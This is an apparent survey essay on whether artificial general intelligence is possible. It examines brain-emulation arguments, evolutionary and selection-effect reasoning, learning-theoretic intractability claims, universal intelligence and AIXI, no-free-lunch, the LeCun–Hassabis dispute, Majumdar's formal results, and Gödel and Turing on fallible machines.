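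A more ordinary worry is that a brain does not produce human abilities by itself. A girl who grew up without language or teaching could have a healthy brain and still be unable to do algebra. Most definitions of AGI refer to the abilities of people who have spent years at school and who work with pens, books and computers. Schooling and tools are physical too, so the argument still works if we add them to the second premise. But it then shows only that a machine could match an educated person if it had a suitable education or some substitute for one.

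The third premise says that a machine could do what the brain does "in the respects that matter", and philosophers disagree about which respects those are. A computer simulation of a storm makes nothing wet, whereas a simulation of a pocket calculator does add. John Searle and Ned Block argue that thinking is more like the storm, so a perfect imitation of a person might have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but points out that he can avoid the dispute by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. Most definitions of AGI also rely only on behaviour. A system that can do everything in the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues meets their definition whether or not it is conscious.

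Other critics say that human thought goes beyond what any computer can do. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose base this claim on Gödel's theorem, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that the brain does not work by following rules. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be a conventional computer. Penrose, for example, thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, engineers could try to build a device that uses the same processes. This reply saves the simple version of the existence argument but not Deutsch's, because he claims that a general-purpose computer is enough.

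### Whether anyone can model the brain

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject the third premise in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. According to the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022), they argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that runs on a computer. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Smith says that overcoming the barrier would take a greater mathematical revolution than the invention of calculus. He and Landgrebe think engineers cannot even build a machine to rival a crow.

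Rapaport (2024) sets out their reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. They argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human brain, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. The brain is a complex system, and complex systems do not allow such models. Their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two of their history, averaging it over time loses information, and any approximation drifts away from the real system exponentially fast. They conclude that we cannot emulate the brain, so AGI is impossible.

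William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, replies that "cannot" may mean either that we know of no mathematical method for modelling complex systems or that there could never be one. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but their evidence supports only the first. They say that modelling such systems is mathematically impossible, like solving the halting problem, which would take a program that can determine whether any given program will ever stop. Mathematicians have proved the latter impossible, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. Instead they survey current methods and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought that a suitable advance in mathematics would never come. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

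Rapaport also asks why the model must be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars have the reliability of a mathematical proof, but human drivers don't have it, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough. People act on partial knowledge of the world all the time, and Rapaport thinks they have to, because anyone who tried to take in every detail would be too overwhelmed to act.

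The cells in any two people's brains differ in many ways. Rapaport argues from this kind of variation that there is no generic brain to emulate, only a range of human intelligence, and that an AGI has to fall somewhere within that range.

Small errors in a weather model grow so quickly that it cannot predict whether it will rain in Paris a year from today, but it can still produce a year of realistic Parisian weather. Similarly, a model of a brain might soon fail to predict what a particular woman will say but still talk as sensibly as she does. Landgrebe and Smith's argument from exponential drift counts against predicting what a particular person will do, but no definition of AGI requires that.

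Rapaport's reply about perfection is therefore stronger than his reply about future mathematics, which shows only that Landgrebe and Smith have not proved their case. Rapaport does not prove the opposite either, since he gives no partial model that is good enough. The comparison with perpetual motion is also poor. The laws of physics rule out a perpetual motion machine and nobody has seen one, but there are billions of working brains. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that brains are not machines, because they define a machine as something inanimate, without living cells, so part of their disagreement with Chalmers is about the word "machine".

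### Possible in principle and feasible to build

Even if the existence argument is sound, people may not be able to build an AGI. Something is possible in principle if the laws of physics allow it, and feasible if people could make it with the knowledge, money and time they are likely to have. Deutsch's argument concerns only what is possible in principle, because it assumes the computer has enough time and memory. A program that needed more bits of memory than there are atoms in the galaxy would satisfy the argument, but nobody could run it.

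Deutsch himself separates the claim that AGI is possible from the claim that it is near. In the essay where he said that AGI must be possible, he also said that the field had made no progress whatever in sixty years, because researchers had the wrong theory of knowledge. According to *Knowledge creation and its risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of a later talk, he thinks AGI is inevitable but very hard to achieve, and sees no sign that it is imminent. He wrote the essay before today's language models existed, but he also holds that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, so he would not necessarily count their success as evidence against his view.

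He does offer one reason for optimism. Humans can create new explanations and apes cannot, so whatever gives humans this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concludes that we might lack only a single idea, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". His caution is warranted because even a short answer may be very hard to find, just as a password of twenty random characters is easy to write down but could take more than a lifetime to guess.

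Chalmers argues from evolution that a way to build human-level intelligence is not so hard to find. If a blind process found one, engineers should be able to. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of this argument. In the first, evolution's success may be a sign that the problem is fairly easy, so we could expect engineers to solve it by some method of their own. In the second, engineers could repeat what evolution did by simulating it on fast computers.

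Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing power it would take to simulate evolution. The world contains about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, that makes 10<sup>24</sup> neurons, which they multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, giving 10<sup>25</sup>. Simulating one second of a neuron's activity takes about 1,000 operations with a very simple model. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than real time, so it would need 10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>37</sup> operations per second.

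The fastest supercomputer at the time performed about 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. Ordinary computers had recently become ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, and at that rate making up the difference would take about 140 years. With other models of the neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's estimates range from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second.

Engineers would not have to copy evolution's waste. Much of natural selection went into traits a computer does not need, such as immune systems, and it was not directed at intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup>, 10<sup>10</sup>, or even 10<sup>25</sup>, but they cannot tell which. They doubt that the savings would be large enough. Their calculation does not affect the other hope, that engineers will find a method of their own,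 but that hope depends on how hard the problem was for evolution.

### Why we would exist even if intelligence were hard to evolve

Intelligence could have been very hard to evolve even though it did evolve on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom explain why by comparing two possibilities. In one, most planets with life eventually produce intelligent beings. In the other, intelligence takes so much luck that only one living planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> produces any. In both cases, everyone who is around to ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we can't tell which possibility is real from the fact that it evolved here. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them.

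The effect can also hide how hard each step was. In an illustration that Shulman and Bostrom borrow from the economist Robin Hanson, people try to pick five locks by trial and error, one after another. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but everyone has only one hour, and we hear only from those who open all five. They report that the last three locks took about the same time, perhaps a quarter or a third of an hour each. Even if one of those three took a million years on average, successful attempts would still open it in about the same time. Someone who had only these reports would badly underestimate how hard the hardest lock was. We are in a similar position with evolution, because we have only one successful case to study, our own.

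Whether this ruins the evolutionary argument depends partly on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, which philosophers have not settled. Suppose you know that God tossed a fair coin and created ten people if it landed heads and a thousand if it landed tails, and you find that you exist. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist. Someone would find herself existing either way, so heads and tails remain equally likely. According to the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is evidence that there are many observers, so you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads.

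The same rules apply to planets. The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more beings like us. Some philosophers see this as a reason to reject the assumption, since it would let us overrule almost any amount of biological evidence by reasoning alone. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the fact that we evolved is no evidence about how hard it was, so we have to look at the details of how it happened.

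It was probably not extraordinarily hard for evolution to get from simple nervous systems to clever animals. The selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors became intelligent, so cleverness in other lineages is evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses and crows have since independently evolved good memories and tool use. A crow called Betty, for example, bent a piece of wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. We have no such evidence about the step from clever animals to people, because human-level intelligence has evolved only once on Earth.

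In Hanson's example, the time left after the last lock tends to be about as long as each hard lock took. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably remain habitable for roughly another billion, so there cannot have been very many hard steps. If there had been seven, only 21 per cent of planets like ours that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one of these steps is likely to have fallen in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. That fits Deutsch's suggestion that we lack only one idea. But the method doesn't limit how hard each step was, so that single step could still have needed enormous luck.

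Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument but do not "cripple" it. These effects do not affect Chalmers's emulation argument, because someone who copies a brain does not have to find the design again. They also have no bearing on whether AGI is possible in principle, because people would still be intelligent even if Earth were the only planet with intelligent life.

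### Learning human behaviour from data

Developers now mostly train AI systems on examples, many of which are records of what people have written or done. None of them builds AI systems by rerunning evolution or copying a brain cell by cell. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) to have proved that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Their proof concerns how long it would take to produce such a system by learning from data. They still consider it useful for cognitive science to think of the mind as a computer.

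Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can draw on examples of what people do in different situations. She has to find a program of limited size that matches people's responses noticeably better than chance. They argue that a fast general method for doing this would also solve a problem known to be NP-hard.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A timetable for a large school, for example, is easier to check than to find. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, where "fast" means that the running time does not explode as the problem grows. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists, and Hassabis tells Manyika that he doubts it too. If they are right, there is no fast general method for the engineer's task either. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the near future will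 be at best a "decoy", which looks like human cognition without being it.

Michael Guerzhoy replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the theorem they introduce as one about human behaviour covers a broader class of patterns. The proof allows situations and behaviours to be paired in any pattern, provided that a computer can quickly generate examples of it, so it shows that no fast method can learn every such pattern. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, or a family of them, and may be much easier to learn than the worst case.

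File compression works in a similar way. No program can shorten every possible file, because there are fewer short files than long ones. But programs shorten photographs very well, because neighbouring points tend to have similar colours. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, describes the theorem as showing that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That condition is crucial, and Guerzhoy argues that human beings may well satisfy some additional assumptions.

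Hassabis is optimistic about learning in general for a similar reason. An average protein could fold into about 10<sup>300</sup> shapes, he tells Manyika, so a computer that checked them one by one would need longer than the age of the universe. AlphaFold finds roughly the right shape in seconds because real proteins fold in regular ways, which it learned from about 150,000 known structures. Hassabis suspects that most natural systems have similar structure. But success with proteins does not show that human thought is equally regular, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown this. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

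The theorem does not establish that AGI is out of reach unless someone shows that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst patterns the proof allows. It does show that developers cannot assume a large number of examples will be enough, because that depends on how regular human behaviour is. Even if the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would only rule out learning that behaviour quickly from examples. It would not make AGI impossible in principle or rule out copying the brain's mechanism instead.

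"Decoy" is also a misleading word if AGI means a system with human abilities. A wooden duck is a decoy because it lacks a duck's abilities, such as swimming away or laying eggs. A system that matched a well-educated adult would have the adult's abilities, even if cognitive scientists thought it was a poor model of the mind.

### From one person to everyone combined

The existence argument is most convincing when the comparator is a single person. A person can hold a conversation, learn to drive and plan a wedding, so one physical system can have all those abilities at once. This is enough to show that AGI is possible under Chalmers's definition, which requires only the intelligence of an average human, and nearly enough under a definition that uses "a well-educated adult". It is not enough under a definition that requires every ability any human has ever had, because nobody has had them all.

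For each ability, there is a brain that has it, but it does not follow that one brain has every ability, just as it does not follow from everyone's having a mother that one woman is everyone's mother. Hassabis makes this mistake when he appeals to Einstein and Mozart. It is easy to miss because the two claims sound alike.

Defenders can fill the gap by adding the premise that any human brain could have learned whatever any other has learned. Hassabis suggests something like it when he says that all the great artists, scientists and philosophers had the same brain architecture. Deutsch thinks that every person can in principle understand any explanation. The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast challenged him, asking whether "the village idiot" could have created the theory of quantum computing, and cited a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy,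 unable to do things like add up a bank deposit slip.

These figures do not refute Deutsch, because they show what people can do now, not what they could have learned with other teachers or stronger motives. But many of those adults presumably went to school for years, which makes it harder to believe that only opportunity separates them from Einstein. People could share an architecture and still differ in ability, just as two computers of the same design can differ a great deal in speed and memory.

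Even if a brain could learn any human ability, it doesn't follow that it could learn all of them together. A boy of fifteen may be able to become either a jockey or a sumo wrestler, but not both, because one requires him to stay light and the other to grow very heavy. Mental skills don't usually conflict so directly, but they compete for time, and a human life is too short to master them all. The premise therefore supports the possibility of a machine that could learn whatever any person can, which is one way to read Hassabis's emphasis on learning. To support the possibility of a machine that already has all human abilities, we would also have to assume that it has much more time or memory than a person.

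That assumption is plausible for machines. If engineers could build one system equal to Einstein and another equal to Mozart, they could presumably connect them and add a program that sends each task to the right one. Humanity as a whole is also a physical system, and it has every human ability, so by Deutsch's argument a large enough computer could imitate all of us at once. But a collection of specialists may be poor at tasks that require combining several kinds of expertise. For example, a physicist and a composer working together may not be able to write a good opera about relativity. Whether the collection would count as one system with all our abilities or as a group of separate systems depends on whether the definition covers such tasks.

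Chalmers recognises a similar limit. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and he does not think emulation alone leads to one, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Engineers would also have to run the copy faster, modify it, or use it to find a better method. Chalmers thinks they probably could, but he argues for this separately, because the existence of human intelligence does not establish it.

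The existence argument does not support the possibility of a machine that is never wrong. People misremember names, make arithmetic mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs, and a faithful emulation of a brain would do the same. Deutsch thinks error is part of how intelligence works. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that we learn by making guesses and finding out which are mistaken, and he expects an AGI to learn the same way.

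## Formal results on intelligence without limits

Some theorists define intelligence without mentioning people, as success across every task a computer could generate. They can prove theorems about this ideal, and critics of AGI often use such theorems against human-level definitions too. Whether a theorem applies to those definitions depends on its assumptions.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known measure of this kind, universal intelligence, in 2007. They start from the informal idea that an intelligent agent can achieve goals in many different environments, and turn it into a formula:

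Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything a computer program could simulate that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a card game or a maze. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and Σ means we add up the results for all environments.

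The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> gives simple environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1.

Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earned the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere would score 0.5. A generalist that earned 0.6 of the full reward in each would score 0.525, so it would count as slightly more intelligent.

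Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as infeasible, but Legg and Hutter set no pass mark. Υ is a scale, like temperature, on which every agent has some score. Although there are infinitely many environments, their weights shrink so quickly that a finite list of them accounts for almost all of the total. An agent with a large enough table of responses could come as close as we like to the maximum score, but the table might be far too big to build.

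### AIXI and why no computer can run it

Hutter's theory also describes an ideal agent, AIXI, which has the highest possible Υ. Before each action, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then finds the plan that would earn the most reward on average across those programs, and takes its first step.

Suppose AIXI has pulled a lever twenty times and received a reward each time. A program in which the lever always gives a reward is shorter than one in which it stops after twenty pulls, because the second program has to include the number twenty. AIXI therefore gives more weight to the rewards continuing. It could still be wrong, and it would lose its first games of chess while learning the rules. Although AIXI is an ideal agent, it still has to learn from its mistakes and revise its beliefs.

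No computer can run AIXI. If one could, it could also run the part of AIXI that predicts its next observation. Someone could then write a program that repeatedly runs this predictor, checks whether it gives 0 or 1 the higher probability, and prints the other digit. Since a computer could generate this sequence, AIXI should eventually learn to predict it. But the predictor would be wrong about every digit, which is a contradiction. The same argument shows that every learner a computer can run will fail to learn some computable sequence.

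Hutter also described a limited version that considers only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a certain time. A computer could run this in principle, but the number of programs doubles with every extra bit of length. There are about 10<sup>301</sup> programs of 1,000 bits, roughly the length of one sentence of text, so nobody could check them all.

An agent's universal intelligence depends on the programming language used to describe environments. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long in one language may take 60 bits in another, which would divide its weight by about 10<sup>15</sup>. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that AIXI can behave very stupidly if the language is badly chosen. Someone therefore has to choose a language before the measure can rank agents, just as someone has to choose tasks and weights for a human-level definition.

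### The "no free lunch" theorem

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known "no free lunch" theorem, which is about methods of searching for the best solution to a problem. Majumdar states the version for learning, in which all learning methods have the same expected error if we average uniformly over every pattern they might have to learn.

Suppose a girl wants to know which of four kinds of mushroom are edible. Each kind is either edible or poisonous, so there are 16 possible patterns. After she finds out about three of the kinds, two patterns remain possible, and they differ only in whether the fourth kind is edible. If all 16 patterns were equally likely at the start, she has a 50 per cent chance of guessing the fourth kind correctly, whatever method she uses.

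Uniform averaging treats every pattern as equally likely. If that were true, experience would be useless for prediction, and a thousand sunrises would be no evidence that the sun will rise tomorrow. In our world, mushrooms that look alike are often related and contain similar poisons, so some methods of guessing do better than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments instead of averaging uniformly, which is why AIXI can outperform other agents without contradicting the theorem.

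Majumdar concludes that no learner is general independently of the tasks it faces. This is true in the sense that every learner must assume something about the world, but the assumption can be as broad as "simple patterns are more common than complicated ones". The theorem does not limit how many kinds of task one system can learn in a world with regular patterns. Goldfeder and colleagues claim that definitions of AGI fail if they claim true generality. The theorem therefore gives their position little support unless "true generality" means doing best on every possible problem, which human-level definitions do not require.

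### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun thinks that human intelligence is not general. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him telling an audience in Paris that it is "quite specialized" and that AGI is therefore a misnomer. He went further in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20*, a podcast interview published on 15 December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said there that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. As an example, he said that people play chess badly compared with computers because they lack the speed and memory to search through many possible moves.

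Hassabis replied in a post on X later that month that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued, as he later did to Manyika, that brains are approximate Turing machines and so could in theory learn anything computable, although they must specialise in practice. He said that today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines too. He also thought chess supported his side better than LeCun's, because people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747. Elon Musk posted "Demis is right", Webull reports.

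LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words. He accepted that a brain might be able to compute anything in theory, but said it would be extremely inefficient at most problems. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, later expanded on this reply. They say they understand the difference between general and universal intelligence, and they argue that humans have neither, because limited memory, time and attention let people handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". In their view, people feel general because they can't see what they are missing.

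A brain could represent only a tiny fraction of the possible rules for sorting even small pictures into two groups. A black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 dots can take about 10<sup>120</sup> forms. A rule has to give a yes or a no for each form, so there are about 2 to the power of 10<sup>120</sup> such rules. A memory of n bits can represent at most 2<sup>n</sup> different rules. If a brain could store 10<sup>16</sup> bits, which is a generous guess, it could represent at most 2 to the power of 10<sup>16</sup> of them.

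However, this is true of every physical system. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, and a computer that stored one bit in each could also hold almost none of the rules. If this makes people "not general", nothing could be general, and the word could not distinguish a person from a chess program. Nearly all of these rules are also patternless, so the only way to learn one would be to memorise the answer for every picture, and nobody has any use for such a rule. It is better to judge generality by how many useful tasks people can learn, which the number of possible rules does not measure.

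Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has the opposite problem, because almost anything counts as general by that standard. A home computer from the 1980s could run any program if it had unlimited time and memory, but nobody would call it an AGI. A person with enough paper could follow a chess program by hand, but if the program carries out 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second and she carries out one, she would need more than 3,000 years to work through one second of its play. She also wouldn't have learned chess, because being able to follow any instructions is different from being able to work them out from experience. If the brain is a kind of computer, as Hassabis believes, the argument about AIXI's predictor shows that the brain would never learn to predict some computable sequences, however much data it had.

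Hassabis's point about inventing chess is more persuasive, because it concerns what people have done with limited time and memory. It supports the claim that people are general over a wide range of tasks, which is all that a human-level definition requires. LeCun can accept that claim and still object to the word "general".

### Majumdar's definition and its dependence on the tasks

Majumdar defines AGI relative to a mix of tasks, each with its own probability, and a budget of resources. A system must also meet nine requirements. It must have breadth, adapt quickly to new tasks, improve at some tasks by practicing others, combine skills, and remain robust to small changes in a task. It must also pursue goals without reprogramming, benefit from tools, judge its own chances of success accurately, and obey constraints such as safety rules. Majumdar derives four main results, which he thinks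 show that any claim about AGI is undefined unless the speaker specifies the tasks and the budget.

Majumdar first proves that a system can be an AGI relative to one mix of tasks and not relative to another. Suppose a system scores 90 per cent on letters and 40 per cent on sums. Its average is 80 per cent if four-fifths of its tasks are letters, but only 50 per cent if four-fifths are sums. His proof uses the most extreme case, in which one test consists entirely of a task the system does well and the other entirely of a task it does badly. He assumes only that the system's performance varies from task to task, which is true of any real system.

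This is a good reason to say which tasks a definition covers, and Majumdar is right that a forecast of when AGI will arrive means little unless the tasks are specified. But his further conclusion that no definition can be independent of the mix of tasks does not follow. He proves that a system's lowest average over all possible mixes equals its score on its worst task, so a system that passes every task on a list passes under any mix of them. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is close to this, since it requires full marks in all ten domains.

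Majumdar dislikes rules of this kind because adding one very hard task to the list can make every system fail. This disadvantage is a reason to choose the list carefully. Once the list is fixed, though, nobody has to decide how often each task comes up.

### Whether small shifts can destroy AGI

Majumdar's second result is that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being an AGI. He measures the size of a change by how much probability moves between tasks.

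Suppose a system must average at least 90 per cent to pass, and it currently averages 95. If 1 per cent of the probability moves to other tasks, the worst case is that the system got full marks on the tasks that lost probability and gets nothing on those that gained it. The average then falls by one point to 94, and the system still passes. A shift of 6 per cent could lower the average to 89 and make the system fail, but a shift of less than 5 per cent could not.

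Majumdar's breadth requirement concerns the share of tasks a system passes instead of its average score, but the same limit applies. If a system may fail 10 per cent of tasks and currently fails 5 per cent, a shift of 1 per cent can raise its failures to 6 per cent at most. His theorem covers only shifts larger than the share of failures allowed, which is 10 per cent here. Arbitrarily small shifts would be enough, as he then claims, only if the system were already at its limit or if no failures were allowed, and his definition always allows some. He makes a similar mistake in his theorem about robustness, where he says that a system is not robust if a change to the tasks makes it do significantly worse on any share of them, although his requirement allows this on a small share.

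The other requirements might be more fragile than breadth. Transfer depends on which tasks the system practised on. If it practised on 100 tasks, a shift of 1 per cent has a 63 per cent chance of changing at least one of them, which might produce a very different system. But a shift of 0.001 per cent has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of changing any, so a system that comfortably meets the requirement will still meet it after a small enough shift.

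The requirement that a system judge its own chances accurately does escape the limit. Majumdar applies it to every range of confidence, including ranges the system rarely uses. Suppose a system attempts 100,000 tasks, reports 90 per cent confidence on 100 of them, and is right on 90 of those. Someone then replaces 100 of the other tasks, 0.1 per cent of the total, with tasks that the system fails while reporting 90 per cent confidence. It now reports 90 per cent confidence on 200 tasks and is right on 90 of them, or 45 per cent. If it uses some levels of confidence even more rarely, an even smaller shift can have the same effect.

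Majumdar's conclusion can therefore be true of his full definition, but not for the reason he gives. The conclusion depends on a strict rule about confidence, which none of the five main human-level definitions contains. A tester could also avoid the problem by checking only the confidence ranges the system uses often.

Large shifts are a more serious worry. A company may test a system on exam questions and then sell it to people who ask about their tax returns, which moves nearly all of the probability to new tasks. The exam results then guarantee almost nothing about how well the system will do on the new tasks.

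### Whether transfer has a limit

The third result is supposed to show that a system can transfer only a limited amount of what it learns to new tasks. In one sense this is obvious, since a system that scores 30 per cent without practice can improve by at most 70 points. Majumdar's theorem, however, is about something else. It limits the difference between a system's average score on the tasks it practised on and its average on all tasks of that kind:

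expected difference ≤ √(2I/n)

Here n is the number of practice tasks and I measures how much the trained system reveals about which tasks it practised on. The practice tasks must be independent random samples from the mix of tasks the system will later face. If I is 50 and n is 10,000, the expected difference is at most 0.1, or ten points. With the same I and a million practice tasks, it is at most one point.

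A teacher has the same problem when a pupil gets full marks on an exercise he has seen before. His mark is a poor guide to how he will do on new questions if he has memorised the answers, and a better one if he has retained very little about the particular questions. A small I therefore means that the practice scores are close to the true ones. Majumdar draws the opposite conclusion, that a small I makes practice scores unreliable as evidence of transfer.

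In an appendix, Majumdar gives another inequality that does concern transfer itself. It limits the benefit of practice by how much information the practice tasks carry about the particular new task. But if the tasks are independent samples, the practice tasks carry no such information, and the inequality would mean that practice never helps. This is false, since practising sums helps with new sums even when all the sums are picked at random. If practice never helped, no system could meet his requirement that practice improve performance, so nothing could be an AGI by his definition.

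Testers can use the valid theorem to judge how far to trust scores on familiar tasks, which matters for any human-level definition that relies on tests. The theorem does not limit how widely a system can apply what it has learned.

### Whether anyone can certify an AGI

Majumdar's last main result is that no procedure can take any system's code and always determine correctly whether it is an AGI. He derives this from a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, such as whether they ever print the number 7. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can determine for every program whether it has the property.

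This is hard to decide because a program may run forever, and one that has not printed a 7 after a million years might still print one later. But Majumdar considers only systems with a fixed budget of time and computing power, so a tester can run each one until it finishes or the budget runs out. If there are finitely many tasks, she can in principle try them all and calculate the result. If there are infinitely many, she can try the most common ones until they cover 99.9 per cent of the probability. She then knows the share of tasks the system passes to within 0.1 points, which is enough to decide whether the system is broad enough unless that share is extremely close to the pass mark. Rice's theorem does not apply directly to such systems, and Majumdar does not give a separate proof for them. His Gödel-style argument relies on the same step.

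Even without a budget, Rice's theorem would rule out only a procedure that is right about every program. No program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, but a program that prints "hello" and then exits clearly does stop. Majumdar infers that plans for AI systems to improve themselves make no sense if each system has to check that its successor is an AGI. But such a system would need to be right only about its own successor, which it could design to be easy to check.

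Testers cannot try every task, so they use a sample. Majumdar also claims that for any method of judging from a sample, there are two mixes of tasks, one on which the system qualifies and one on which it doesn't, and the method has at least a 50 per cent chance of being wrong about one of them. His proof compares a mix on which the system passes often enough with one on which it fails too often. But a tester could easily tell some such pairs apart. If the system never fails on the first mix and fails more than 10 per cent of tasks on the second, the chance of seeing no failures in a random sample of 100 tasks from the second is less than 3 in 100,000.

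The claim is much closer to the truth for borderline systems. If the limit is 10 per cent, a tester would need an enormous sample to distinguish a system that fails 9.99 per cent of tasks from one that fails 10.01. Like other examiners, she can state a margin of error and give no verdict on systems that fall within it.

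## Formal results on a reasoner that is never wrong

Theorists can also idealise intelligence by imagining a reasoner that never makes a mistake. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems which imply that no computer program can prove every truth of arithmetic without also proving something false. Critics have used these and similar theorems to argue that no machine can match a human mind.

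### The idealised reasoner

The idealised reasoner asserts every truth about some subject (it is complete), asserts nothing false (it is sound), and never withdraws an assertion.

Each property is easy to achieve alone. A program that prints every possible sentence about numbers is complete, since the true ones are among them, and a program that prints nothing is sound. A person can avoid revising a false belief by refusing to discuss it. Being both complete and sound is difficult. A reasoner that was both for arithmetic would never need to revise anything, because the truths of arithmetic do not change.

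Soundness requires more than logical consistency. A detective novel can be consistent even though none of its events happened. AIXI, the ideal agent in Hutter's theory, is not an idealised reasoner in this sense, because it revises its beliefs as it learns.

### What Gödel proved

Gödel's theorems are about formal systems. A formal system has axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules for deriving further statements from them, all precise enough for a computer to check any proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains that, by the first theorem, if a consistent formal system can prove a moderate amount of arithmetic, there is at least one true statement it cannot prove.

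Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that claims about what a system can prove became claims about numbers. He then wrote a sentence, G, which amounts to "The system cannot prove this sentence". If the system could prove G, it could also check that proof by arithmetic, and so prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

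Adding G to the axioms makes G provable, but the enlarged system has a new sentence of the same kind that it cannot prove.

The second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. It can prove that if it is consistent, then G is true. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which the first theorem rules out.

Together these theorems rule out an idealised reasoner that runs on a computer, because no program can print every truth of arithmetic without also printing a falsehood, however fast the computer is and however much memory it has. But a program can be sound and incomplete, and can even be both sound and complete about a simpler subject. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a formal system can settle every question about whole numbers that involves addition but not multiplication. The human-level definitions require far less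 than completeness, since a well-educated adult knows only a tiny part of arithmetic.

### Turing on machines that make mistakes

Turing thought that Gödel's theorems were no obstacle to intelligent machines. In February 1947, he told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). He added that we can infer nothing from the theorems about how intelligent a machine could be if it were not expected to be infallible.

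Turing returned to the subject in the paper that introduced his test (Turing, 1950). He considered a digital computer with unlimited memory that answers yes-or-no questions, some of them about other machines. If someone chooses a machine that is related to the computer in a certain simple way and asks how it will behave, the computer will either answer wrongly or never answer.

For example, suppose a program called Contrary uses the computer to predict whether Contrary will ever stop. Contrary then runs forever if the computer outputs yes and stops if it outputs no, so either output is wrong.

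Turing replies that nobody has proved that people are free of such limits. He adds that we may feel superior when a computer gives a wrong answer, but we often give wrong answers ourselves. One machine's error also doesn't show that we are superior to all machines, since another might answer the same question correctly.

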